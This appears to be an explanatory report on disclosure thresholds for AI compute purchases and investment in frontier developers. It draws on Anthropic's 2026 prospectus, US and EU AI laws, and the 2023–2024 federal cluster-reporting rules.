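# Disclosure thresholds for large AI compute purchases and outside investment in frontier developers

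## What is a disclosure threshold, and what would these ones reveal?

A disclosure threshold is a rule that requires someone to report a transaction or holding once it passes a set size. Banks in the United States must report large cash deposits, and investors in listed companies must report large blocks of shares. Lawmakers could apply similar rules to anyone who acquires very large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), and to outsiders who invest very large sums in the companies that build the most capable models.

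### Compute and frontier models

"Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI models, and by extension the chips that supply it. During training, a model learns from data through an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications. Each is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s is the number of operations that a chip, or a group of chips, performs each second. The difference matters in law because training compute describes a model, while FLOP/s describes the hardware.

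The US state laws that now use the term "frontier model" define it as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. A single chip would take too long to do that work, so developers use a cluster, a set of chips networked to work on one task. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so a cluster of 20,000 has a combined peak of about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If 40% of that peak goes into useful work, the cluster needs about 145 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 29 days at the same 40%.

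Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a 20,000-chip cluster draws more than 25 megawatts of electricity. Developers keep building larger clusters because performance has improved fairly predictably with compute. The researchers report that the compute used to train notable models has doubled roughly every six months since about 2010, while computing power per dollar has doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more, so questions about their compute soon involve their funding.

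### The capital that pays for it

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, and its prospectus shows in unusual detail how a frontier developer funds its costs. Compute was its biggest expense, at $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reported that the listing raised $81.3 billion and that seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Most of the seven make or supply AI chips.

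A share normally carries a claim on the company's value and a vote on its affairs, but non-voting stock carries only the claim. Amazon and Google hold their stakes in Anthropic (14.7% and 13.7% of its capital after the listing) entirely in non-voting Class N shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The founders' company holds Class F shares, which have 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic rights. A trust holds Class T shares, which let it elect a majority of the board. A Class N share becomes an ordinary voting share only when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026).

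A convertible note is a loan that the lender can later turn into shares. Amazon and Google bought notes with conversion prices of about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. At $5.05, each $1 billion of notes converts into about 198 million shares, worth $16.4 billion at the $83 offer price. A count of existing shares leaves out these shares until the lender converts the notes. Amazon converted only part of its notes. If it converted all of them, it would own 23.8% of the company.

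An ordinary lender receives interest and repayment but no share of the company, and the borrower need not be the developer. In a $63 billion deal of October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Broadcom guarantees part of the debt. This is supplier finance, in which the seller of the hardware helps the buyer pay for it. Under a separate deal of March 2026, Anthropic may cover up to $42 billion of lease payments by issuing convertible notes to Broadcom at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price. Broadcom could therefore become a lender and shareholder as well as a supplier and guarantor.

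Outsiders knew much less of this a few months earlier. In June, Nolan (2026) could report in *Fortune* only that Amazon held a mix of preferred stock and convertible notes on undisclosed terms. A prospectus can also omit information. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* noted that Anthropic redacted the total of its compute commitments from the 26 October version. Press figures at the time, calculated on different bases, ranged from $518 billion to $807 billion. An updated version put data-centre commitments at $895.4 billion through 2045.

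### Six choices

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The rule compares a quantity with a value, and whoever exceeds the value faces more scrutiny. With a disclosure threshold, the extra scrutiny is a duty to report. Anyone drafting one has to decide what to measure, how high to set the level, what to add together (the aggregation rule), which event starts the duty (the trigger event), who files, and who receives the filing.

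The US report on cash transactions illustrates all six. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* requires a bank or other financial institution to report any deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other transfer of more than $10,000 in currency. The customer does not file, and a deposit of exactly $10,000 is not covered. The transaction itself triggers the report. Under *§ 1010.306 Filing of reports*, the institution then has 15 days to file with FinCEN, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and must keep a copy for five years.

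A rule that adds transactions together takes more drafting. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and either the cash in or the cash out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must count transactions at all its domestic branches together.

Suppose a customer deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon. If the bank knows about both deposits, it reports $11,000. If the customer had instead deposited $6,000 and withdrawn $5,000, the bank would have nothing to report, because the rule totals cash in and cash out separately. Weekend deposits count as the next business day's, so the bank adds $6,000 on Saturday to $5,000 on Monday, but not $6,000 on Friday to $5,000 on Saturday. Without a rule for adding transactions together, a customer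 could avoid every report by splitting deposits, a practice known as structuring.

Policymakers choose the level of a threshold and can vary it with the risk. An order that FinCEN reissued in September 2026 requires money services businesses in certain Texas and New Mexico ZIP codes to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, because FinCEN sees a heightened risk of cartel money there, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. The same month, the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds for banks, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

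For AI, every one of the six is harder to settle:

| Choice | Purchase of compute | Investment in a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of chips, combined speed, or dollars | Dollars, share of capital, or share of votes |
| Level | Enough to train a frontier model, or less | A percentage or a fixed sum |
| Aggregation | Repeat orders, subsidiaries, rented chips | Affiliated funds, unconverted notes |
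| Trigger event | Order, delivery, or start of operation | Commitment, payment, or conversion |
| Who files | Buyer, seller, or the company that rents out the chips | Investor or developer |
| Who receives | A government body or the public | A government body or the public |

The choice of trigger event alone can change the reported amount severalfold. According to Nolan, Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April 2026, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion contingent on milestones. Google would report $40 billion that month if the commitment triggered disclosure, but only $10 billion if payment did.

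### Reporting, licensing and prohibition

A threshold can also trigger a licensing requirement or a prohibition instead of a report, and Bommasani and colleagues give examples of all three from other fields. Under a reporting rule, the activity goes ahead and an authority learns of it. US workplace rules require logs of work-related injuries but partly exempt businesses with ten employees or fewer. Under licensing, the activity must wait for approval. The Clean Air Act requires a permit for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. As an example of a prohibition, federal law bans more than 100 parts per million of lead in any accessible part of a product for young children.

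Governments have tried or considered each of these for compute. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and his successor rescinded, required reports. Since 2022, US export controls have prohibited sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations. Some researchers and companies have proposed requiring a licence for access to very large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues recorded the usual objections to licensing: barriers to competition, centralised power, and capture of the regulator by the firms it regulates.

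Reporting is the mildest of the three. If the threshold is too low, a company files an unnecessary report, whereas a licence requirement at the same level might delay its project for months. A legislator can therefore set a lower threshold for reporting than for licensing. Reporting still has drawbacks, and Sastry and colleagues warned that a regulator's records of who has how much compute would be an attractive target for spies.

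### Why draw a line at all

A model trained with 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP is presumably about as risky as one trained with 1.01 × 10^26, yet only the second counts as a frontier model under state law. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged more generally that most risks "vary continuously", while thresholds set discrete boundaries. They also called thresholds imperfect proxies, since a legislator must choose something measurable even when nobody can fully measure the risk.

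They still favour thresholds for practical reasons. A duty to file either applies to a company or doesn't, so the rule needs a cutoff, and a threshold can exempt small firms that may be unable to bear the burden. US labour law, for instance, exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping. Thresholds also help regulators decide where to look. The Federal Reserve, for example, applies heightened supervision to banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

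The next step is to choose a good proxy. The California study sorted the candidates into properties of the developer (such as headcount), costs (such as training compute), properties of the model (such as test results) and impact (such as number of users). It then assessed when each quantity first becomes known, how easily it can be measured, and whether an outsider can verify it. Outside verification matters because a company that alone decides whether a rule applies to it may exempt itself, a risk the study illustrated with an earlier AI policy in New York.

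Bommasani and colleagues were writing about models and their developers, but compute also does rather well on their questions when they are applied to purchases. The buyer and seller both have figures for the size of an order before any training starts, whereas test results are available only once a model exists. But compute is a weak guide to risk, because it doesn't account for how people distribute and use a model, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that training compute should not be used alone, and works best as a low-effort first filter for deciding who to examine more closely. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to change both the metric and the threshold value.

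### What each purpose needs to know

An authority might want these reports to get early warning of large training efforts, catch chips on their way to barred users, monitor control and competition, or protect financial stability. Each purpose requires different information.

For early warning, the authority needs to know who is assembling a large cluster, where, how fast it will be and when it will start running. According to Sastry and colleagues, before 2023 the US government typically learned of an advanced model only when its developer announced it. A report filed when the compute is ordered could come much sooner. Anthropic, for example, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

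The size of a cluster does not show how it is used, however. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI compute was used to run finished models for users. Tom's Hardware estimated that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026, and training, research and internal use for at least 66%. Anthropic runs all of this compute as one shared pool. A filing about the cluster would show what Anthropic could train, but the authority would have to ask how the company was using it.

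To detect diversion, export-control officials need to trace each chip from maker to reseller to final holder. A high threshold does little to help them, because a smuggler can buy in small lots. Sastry and colleagues described a registry in which producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer, with audits to find missing chips. Because a barred user can also rent compute, the company renting it out should have to run a know-your-customer check to establish who its customer is and who is behind that customer.

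Questions of control and competition start with the beneficial owner, the person who holds the vote or the economic benefit of a share, even if it is registered in another name. Laws define the term differently. US banks must identify everyone who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer, directly or indirectly, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule*. A 25% threshold would miss Amazon's stake in Anthropic even if all its notes were converted to shares, and a threshold based on votes would also miss it because the stake carries none. Yet Amazon and Google both sell compute to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic, as Hindustan Times pointed out. A competition authority would therefore want to see their contracts with Anthropic as well as their ownership percentages.

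Financial supervisors need to know who loses money if a developer cannot pay. Under its guarantee, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $50 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion. Broadcom's largest possible liability is about $43 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a Columbia Business School professor cited by UA.News, said such guarantees may reduce the risk to individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system. A register of large shareholders would show none of this because a guarantee is not a stake, so a supervisor would have to collect details of the loans, leases and guarantees.

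## How do compute buyers and investors differ from the companies AI laws now cover?

Existing AI disclosure laws would supply little of this information. They apply to the company that trains a model, not to the companies that sell it compute or the investors that fund it. A firm with 100,000 H100s has enough compute for about a dozen frontier training runs a year, but these laws don't require it to report anything if it rents out all the chips and trains no models itself.

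### Who counts as a developer

Most of the American texts share the definitions in *California SB 53* (2025). The 10^26 total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change. The law covers a developer that has begun training and intends to pass that total, so it applies from the day training starts, which may be months before the developer reaches the total.

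A "large frontier developer" must also have had gross revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Lawmakers started at $100 million and raised the figure to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

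Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering such things as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers do not have to state in any of these documents how much compute they hold, who supplied it or who paid for it.

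New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It originally applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An amending bill, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced these tests with California's. The discarded cost test came closer to measuring compute purchases, although it counted only the compute that went into a model.

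Unlike California's law, the amended act requires large developers to file a statement naming their bigger owners and exempts Empire AI by name. Empire AI is a sizeable owner of compute, a consortium that runs a shared computing centre for New York's universities and research institutes. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also regulates large frontier developers and will require annual independent audits of them from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

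The European Union's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and therefore to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before training ends, though the duty still depends on a model rather than a purchase of chips.

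The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would keep the 10^26 threshold and add a spending test. A large frontier developer would be one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would fall into the top tier and need assessments from licensed independent organisations. Spending means costs paid or incurred for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for them. A developer that bought $1 billion of chips for training would count the full sum at once, even if it spread the cost over five years in its books.

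The bill would apply both tests on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company could change tiers quickly. Anthropic's revenue for 2023 to 2025 was $5.0 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, so it would have been almost exactly at the upper revenue threshold on 1 January 2026. Its revenue over the next six months was $16.3 billion, which brought its 36-month total to about $21 billion by 1 July. The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation.

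### A cloud company, a new laboratory and a sovereign fund

If a customer rents a cloud company's entire cluster of 100,000 H100s for a month and trains a frontier model on it, the customer becomes a frontier developer and the cloud company does not. The customer does not have to name the cloud company in its transparency report. If twenty customers share the cluster for smaller jobs, there may be no frontier developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, so the laws can apply to them, but only for the models they train and not for the chips they rent to others.

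A new laboratory is harder to dismiss, because it may soon do what the laws are meant to cover. Suppose it orders $3 billion of chips in March 2027 and starts training a frontier model on them in April 2028. For those 13 months, it is not a frontier developer under the California or New York law, or under the federal bill. It becomes one when training begins, but without revenue it is not a large one, so it does not have to publish a risk framework. The spending test in the FRONTIER Act does not change this, because a developer must also meet the revenue test. A laboratory with no revenue could spend $10 billion and stay out of both upper tiers.

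The outcome changes if the laboratory belongs to a large group, because the group's revenue then counts. Two laboratories with the same chips and the same model could therefore have different duties depending on who owns them. However, the U.S. House of Representatives bill defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary" and does not mention direct control. Under a literal reading, a parent that owned the laboratory directly would not be an affiliate, so its revenue would not count. This is probably a drafting slip, and California's definition avoids it with the words "directly or indirectly".

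A sovereign fund does not become a developer by investing in one, however large the investment. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round of February 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The round valued the company at $380 billion, so all the participants together bought about 7.9% of it. Qatar's state fund took part in Anthropic's $13 billion round of September 2025, according to 王's *Anthropic完成130億美元融資 估值近三倍跳至1830億美元*.

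A fund's own revenue would matter only if the fund controlled the developer and so became an affiliate. Even a controlling fund's status as an affiliate is doubtful in New York, where an affiliate must be a "person", which the New York State Senate bill defines as an individual, a company or "any other nongovernmental organization". A fund set up as a company might qualify, but a ministry that invested directly probably would not.

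### Developer, buyer and investor compared

These cases suggest that a purchase or investment rule would need its own definitions, because the people it covers know different things and can do different things:

| | Developer | Compute buyer or provider | Outside investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event to report | Start of training, or a firm plan to train | Order for chips or capacity | Commitment or payment |
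| What it knows | What the model is for and how it performs in tests | Number, type and location of chips, and who rents them | Price, terms, and some of the developer's finances and plans |
| What it controls | Training, security and release | Whether compute arrives, when, and at what price | Votes or board seats, if any, and conditions on later payments |
| How many there are | Few | Depends on the threshold | Potentially many for each developer |
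| Where they are | Mostly the United States | Owner, customer and chips may be in different countries | Anywhere, including foreign governments |

Reports on compute purchases would give regulators early notice, because a developer such as Anthropic orders capacity a year or more before it needs it. An investment may come even earlier, but regulators would learn less from it, since the developer may spend the money on salaries or serving existing customers.

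SB 53 includes a process that could lead to changes in this direction. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. A threshold based on chip orders would meet both criteria well, but the department can only make recommendations to the legislature.

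A compute provider can learn a good deal about its customer beyond the size of the order. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that cloud companies that resell Claude can see Anthropic's pricing and commercial terms, which may influence how they allocate compute. This makes the provider a useful source for an authority, but its reports might also contain the customer's trade secrets.

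Suppliers and investors can slow or stop work on a model, although they do not decide how to train it or when to release it. Anthropic warned in a draft prospectus that its business could suffer if suppliers reduced, repriced or ended its access to compute, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. An investor can have similar influence without a vote. Amazon has no votes, board seat or observer at Anthropic, Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reported. But it has agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing in $5 billion instalments, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a milestone for computing capacity, so Amazon knows the schedule and can withhold money if the capacity is late.

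The number of filers would differ too. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten. Anthropic alone has large contracts with eight suppliers: Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nscale, Lambda and Broadcom (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). A rule that covered every large buyer would also reach companies with no frontier customers. An authority might easily manage a few dozen filers, but nobody can know how many there would be until the threshold is set.

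### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating large AI developers as companies. Regulation would depend on characteristics of the organisation, such as how much it spends on AI research each year, instead of how much compute went into a particular model.

They argue, in part, that training compute has become a worse guide to ability. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a training threshold of 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released its first o1 models, which work through a problem before they answer. The small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. These models also do better when they use more compute to answer, and a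 training threshold doesn't count that compute.

Training compute is also hard to count. A developer might use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy. A legislature has to decide whether the extra operations count, and two states might decide differently. If a model keeps learning after release, its training has no obvious end. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought these questions had answers, but that lawmakers would struggle to write them clearly and keep them current. Developers would also have a reason to keep models just below the threshold.

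Ball and Ramakrishnan argue more broadly that some dangers come from the company rather than from any single model. A developer may guard an important algorithm badly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or combine several modest models into a system more dangerous than any of them. They compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A medicine does not usually change in this way after it leaves the factory, so product-by-product approval suits drugs better than AI.

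One proposal's sample law defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Other suggested versions count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a 10^26-operation test. According to the proposal, a spending trigger would probably need fewer updates than one based on models, and a high threshold would spare start-ups.

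Ball and Ramakrishnan considered two objections to regulating developers by how much they spend. The first was that a developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. They replied that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. The second objection, which they took more seriously, was that a rule for big spenders would miss many of the developers that mattered if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They had no good answer for that case, although they thought the largest developers would still need regulation of their own.

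The argument works well for the new laboratory. A plan to spend $3 billion on training chips would bring it under the sample law before it had a model or revenue, and earlier than SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act would cover it. But outsiders cannot easily check what a company plans to spend. A report of the chip order would provide evidence of the plan, so a purchase threshold could help enforce a company-based law as well as stand alone.

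The exact threshold hardly matters for the current leaders. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or roughly $1 billion a month. At that rate, it would cross the annual threshold by about the end of January.

The sample law would probably not apply to the cloud company, because buying chips to rent out is not obviously research or development. A version based on compute spending could cover the company, but many of the duties Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind would then make little sense. For example, a company without models has no test results to publish. But it could report what chips it owns and who rents them, so the law should probably keep the buyer's duties separate from the developer's.

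The proposal barely covers investors, because their money counts only when the developer spends it, and then as the developer's spending. Most of the reasons for regulating the developer also don't apply to investors, who don't guard model weights or vet the laboratory's staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that regulation should help the public and the government learn about risks early, and information about funding may help a little with that. The better case for investor reports rests on concerns about control, competition and financial exposure.

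### When the supplier is also the investor

The roles of developer, buyer and investor overlap at Anthropic, where several compute suppliers are also shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as primarily "strategic business partners". Sales through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Mint.

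The prospectus put figures on what Anthropic has promised four of these suppliers:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion, up to $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Non-cancellable unless Microsoft commits an uncured material breach |
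| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Largely cancellable on 90 days' notice |

The minimum for Google, the Microsoft figure and the SpaceX notice period come from CNA's report on the confidential September draft. The upper figures for Google and SpaceX come from Kahawatungu's report on the public October filing. The SpaceX figure had been $84.5 billion in September, so the press accounts differ partly because of new contracts.

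The amounts are not directly comparable. Anthropic's minimum payments average about $15 billion a year to Google, $11 billion to Amazon and $5 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once the capacity is available, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1 Shows $895 Billion in Spending Commitments* (2026). That is about $37 billion a year, but if the 90-day notice period applies to the whole enlarged deal, Anthropic is firmly bound for only about $9 billion at any time. SpaceX would therefore rank first under a reporting rule that counted maximum spending, but last under one that counted only binding commitments.

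The overall total is no easier to determine. Anthropic omitted it from its October filing, and had already left the table of obligations blank in its first confidential filing and five confidential amendments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. A total of $895.4 billion followed on 2 November and later rose to $900.9 billion, according to Mint. Both figures exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. Anthropic's commitments had exceeded $417 billion by early 2026, before it published a total, as Reuters reported from the confidential draft.

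Suppliers' filings do not reliably disclose large compute purchases. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that SpaceX's prospectus listed an agreement with Anthropic at $1.25 billion a month, while Google and Amazon reported their larger deals only within company-wide totals or general descriptions. A contract that is very large for the AI industry may not be identifiable in the accounts of a company as large as Google.

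Compute suppliers often agree to invest in a developer when they sell to it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, while Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply computing capacity that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion, CNA reported.

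In April 2026, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, and Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic with an option to add up to $20 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). A compute report from Anthropic would have shown the purchase, and an investment report from Amazon would have shown the $5 billion, but an official who saw only one of them would not learn that Amazon was helping to finance Anthropic's purchases from Amazon. Each filer should have to state whether the other party is also its supplier, customer, lender or shareholder, and attach the related contract if the companies negotiated the two deals together.

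## Which rules have required large compute holdings to be reported?

For almost fifteen months, a US executive order required the owners of very large AI clusters to report them, even if they trained no models. The order lapsed before the government set up a permanent reporting system. Later rules and bills count compute for other purposes, such as keeping American chips from Chinese companies or tracking how much electricity data centres use.

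### The cluster clause of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report. Companies developing the most capable models had to describe their training, security and safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This second requirement applied to companies, individuals and any other organisation, so it could cover a cloud company or a university.

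The order left Commerce to define such a cluster but included an interim definition. The machines had to be in a single data centre, share a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and have a combined theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Network speed matters because chips training one model together must constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves them idle. The machines only needed to be "transitively connected", meaning that a chain of fast links between two machines was enough, even without a direct cable.

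Reaching a peak of 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s, or about half as many if the regulator counts the chip's faster 8-bit arithmetic. That threshold is high enough to exclude a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which can train a frontier model in about five months but reaches at most two-fifths of that peak. The cluster's owner would have had to report as a developer if it trained such a model itself, but would have had nothing to report if it rented the chips to others.

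The clause also did not add together clusters that had the same owner. A company with ten clusters of 40,000 H100s in ten cities would have owned four times the threshold amount, or eight times on the 8-bit count, without having to report any of them. This makes some sense if the aim is to find places where someone could train a very large model quickly, but it is a serious gap for an official who wants to know how much compute one company controls.

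### The proposal of September 2024

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, published a draft regulation in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. Its press release, BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described a duty for leading AI developers and cloud providers. The draft kept the speed threshold but changed much else:

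| | Order of 2023 | Proposal of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Single data centre | No such condition |
| Network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Covered act | Acquiring, developing or possessing | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession |
| When to report | Not specified for clusters | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |

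The faster network test would have excluded some clusters with older equipment. But the draft also dropped the single-site condition, so two buildings with a fast enough connection might have counted as one cluster. This is uncertain because the operative text still referred to "data center networking", which a company could read as the network inside one site.

BIS excluded sparsity, a shortcut in which a chip skips zeros in a calculation. Sparsity doubles the advertised speed of chips such as the H100, so excluding it settled which of two published figures to use. Under a note, one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations. BIS did not specify in either text whether to use the 8-bit or the 16-bit speed, a choice that makes a larger difference than most of the details it did settle.

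The change from "possess" to "coming into possession" may have been unintentional, since BIS's introduction to the draft still referred to companies that possess clusters. Under the operative text, however, a company that had finished its cluster in 2023 and left it unchanged would not have had to report it. The text did not list sales as a reportable activity either, so a register built from these notices could have recorded new clusters but not when their owners sold them.

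#### From notice to follow-up

The duty applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. A foreign company that directly owned a cluster in Texas would apparently not have had to file, although a US subsidiary with the same cluster would have.

Notices were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and each covered plans for the following six months. BIS would therefore have had between three and six months' warning from a company that planned well ahead. A company that expected to acquire a cluster on 14 October would first have reported it on 15 April, six months earlier. If it expected the cluster on 20 October, it would first have reported it on 15 July, because the April notice covered plans only up to mid-October. If a company decided in August to acquire a cluster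 and took delivery in September, BIS would have learned of it afterwards.

The draft did not define "acquiring", and this omission could have mattered more than the quarterly schedule. Suppose the new laboratory places an order in March 2027 for chips that exceed the threshold, receives them in February 2028 and starts training in April 2028. If acquiring means taking delivery, the first notice is due on 15 October 2027. If it means placing the order, the laboratory has to report its plan a year earlier, by 15 October 2026. A laboratory that builds its own cluster might also be "developing" it from the start of construction, in which case the first notice would be due between those two dates.

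After receiving a company's quarterly notice, BIS would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification, though it could have asked for more time to clarify. A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this every quarter. After seven consecutive confirmations, it could have stopped until it had new plans.

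The questions did not fit compute owners well. The draft listed four topics that BIS must cover: training activities and their security, who holds the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protect them, the results of safety testing, and other matters of safety, reliability or national security. A cloud company that trained nothing would have had little to report on the first three. The list did not mention location or total computing power, both of which the order had specifically required. The list was not exhaustive, so BIS could have asked for them, but a future official could also have left them out.

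This emphasis probably followed from the law BIS relied on, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information to assess whether American industry can support national defence. BIS therefore argued that the armed forces would come to depend on advanced models, so the government needed to know how many companies were developing them or had the hardware to do so. It also wanted to know whether the models were reliable, secure against theft, and capable of helping someone build weapons. Most of these questions concern models, so the cluster reports would mainly have helped BIS work out whom to ask.

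#### Cost, penalties and objections

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology companies, exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 filers, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, the filings would have cost $1 million a year, which is trivial for companies that can afford clusters of this size. BIS expected the number of filers to grow but planned to limit that growth by updating the thresholds.

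The draft set no penalty of its own. Under the Act, wilfully refusing to provide required information is a crime that carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine alone would be too small to matter to a company spending billions on chips, though the possibility of prison would worry its executives.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, objected that the order stretched the Act beyond its text and history, because the Act had traditionally been used to boost production and stockpile goods. BIS cited the Act's express power to gather information for industry studies.

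Keeping the reports secret was a more practical difficulty. The Act forbids the government to publish such business information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. Yet under the draft, companies were to email their quarterly notices, which might have revealed, six months ahead, that a company was going to acquire one of the world's largest clusters.

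### What the government collected

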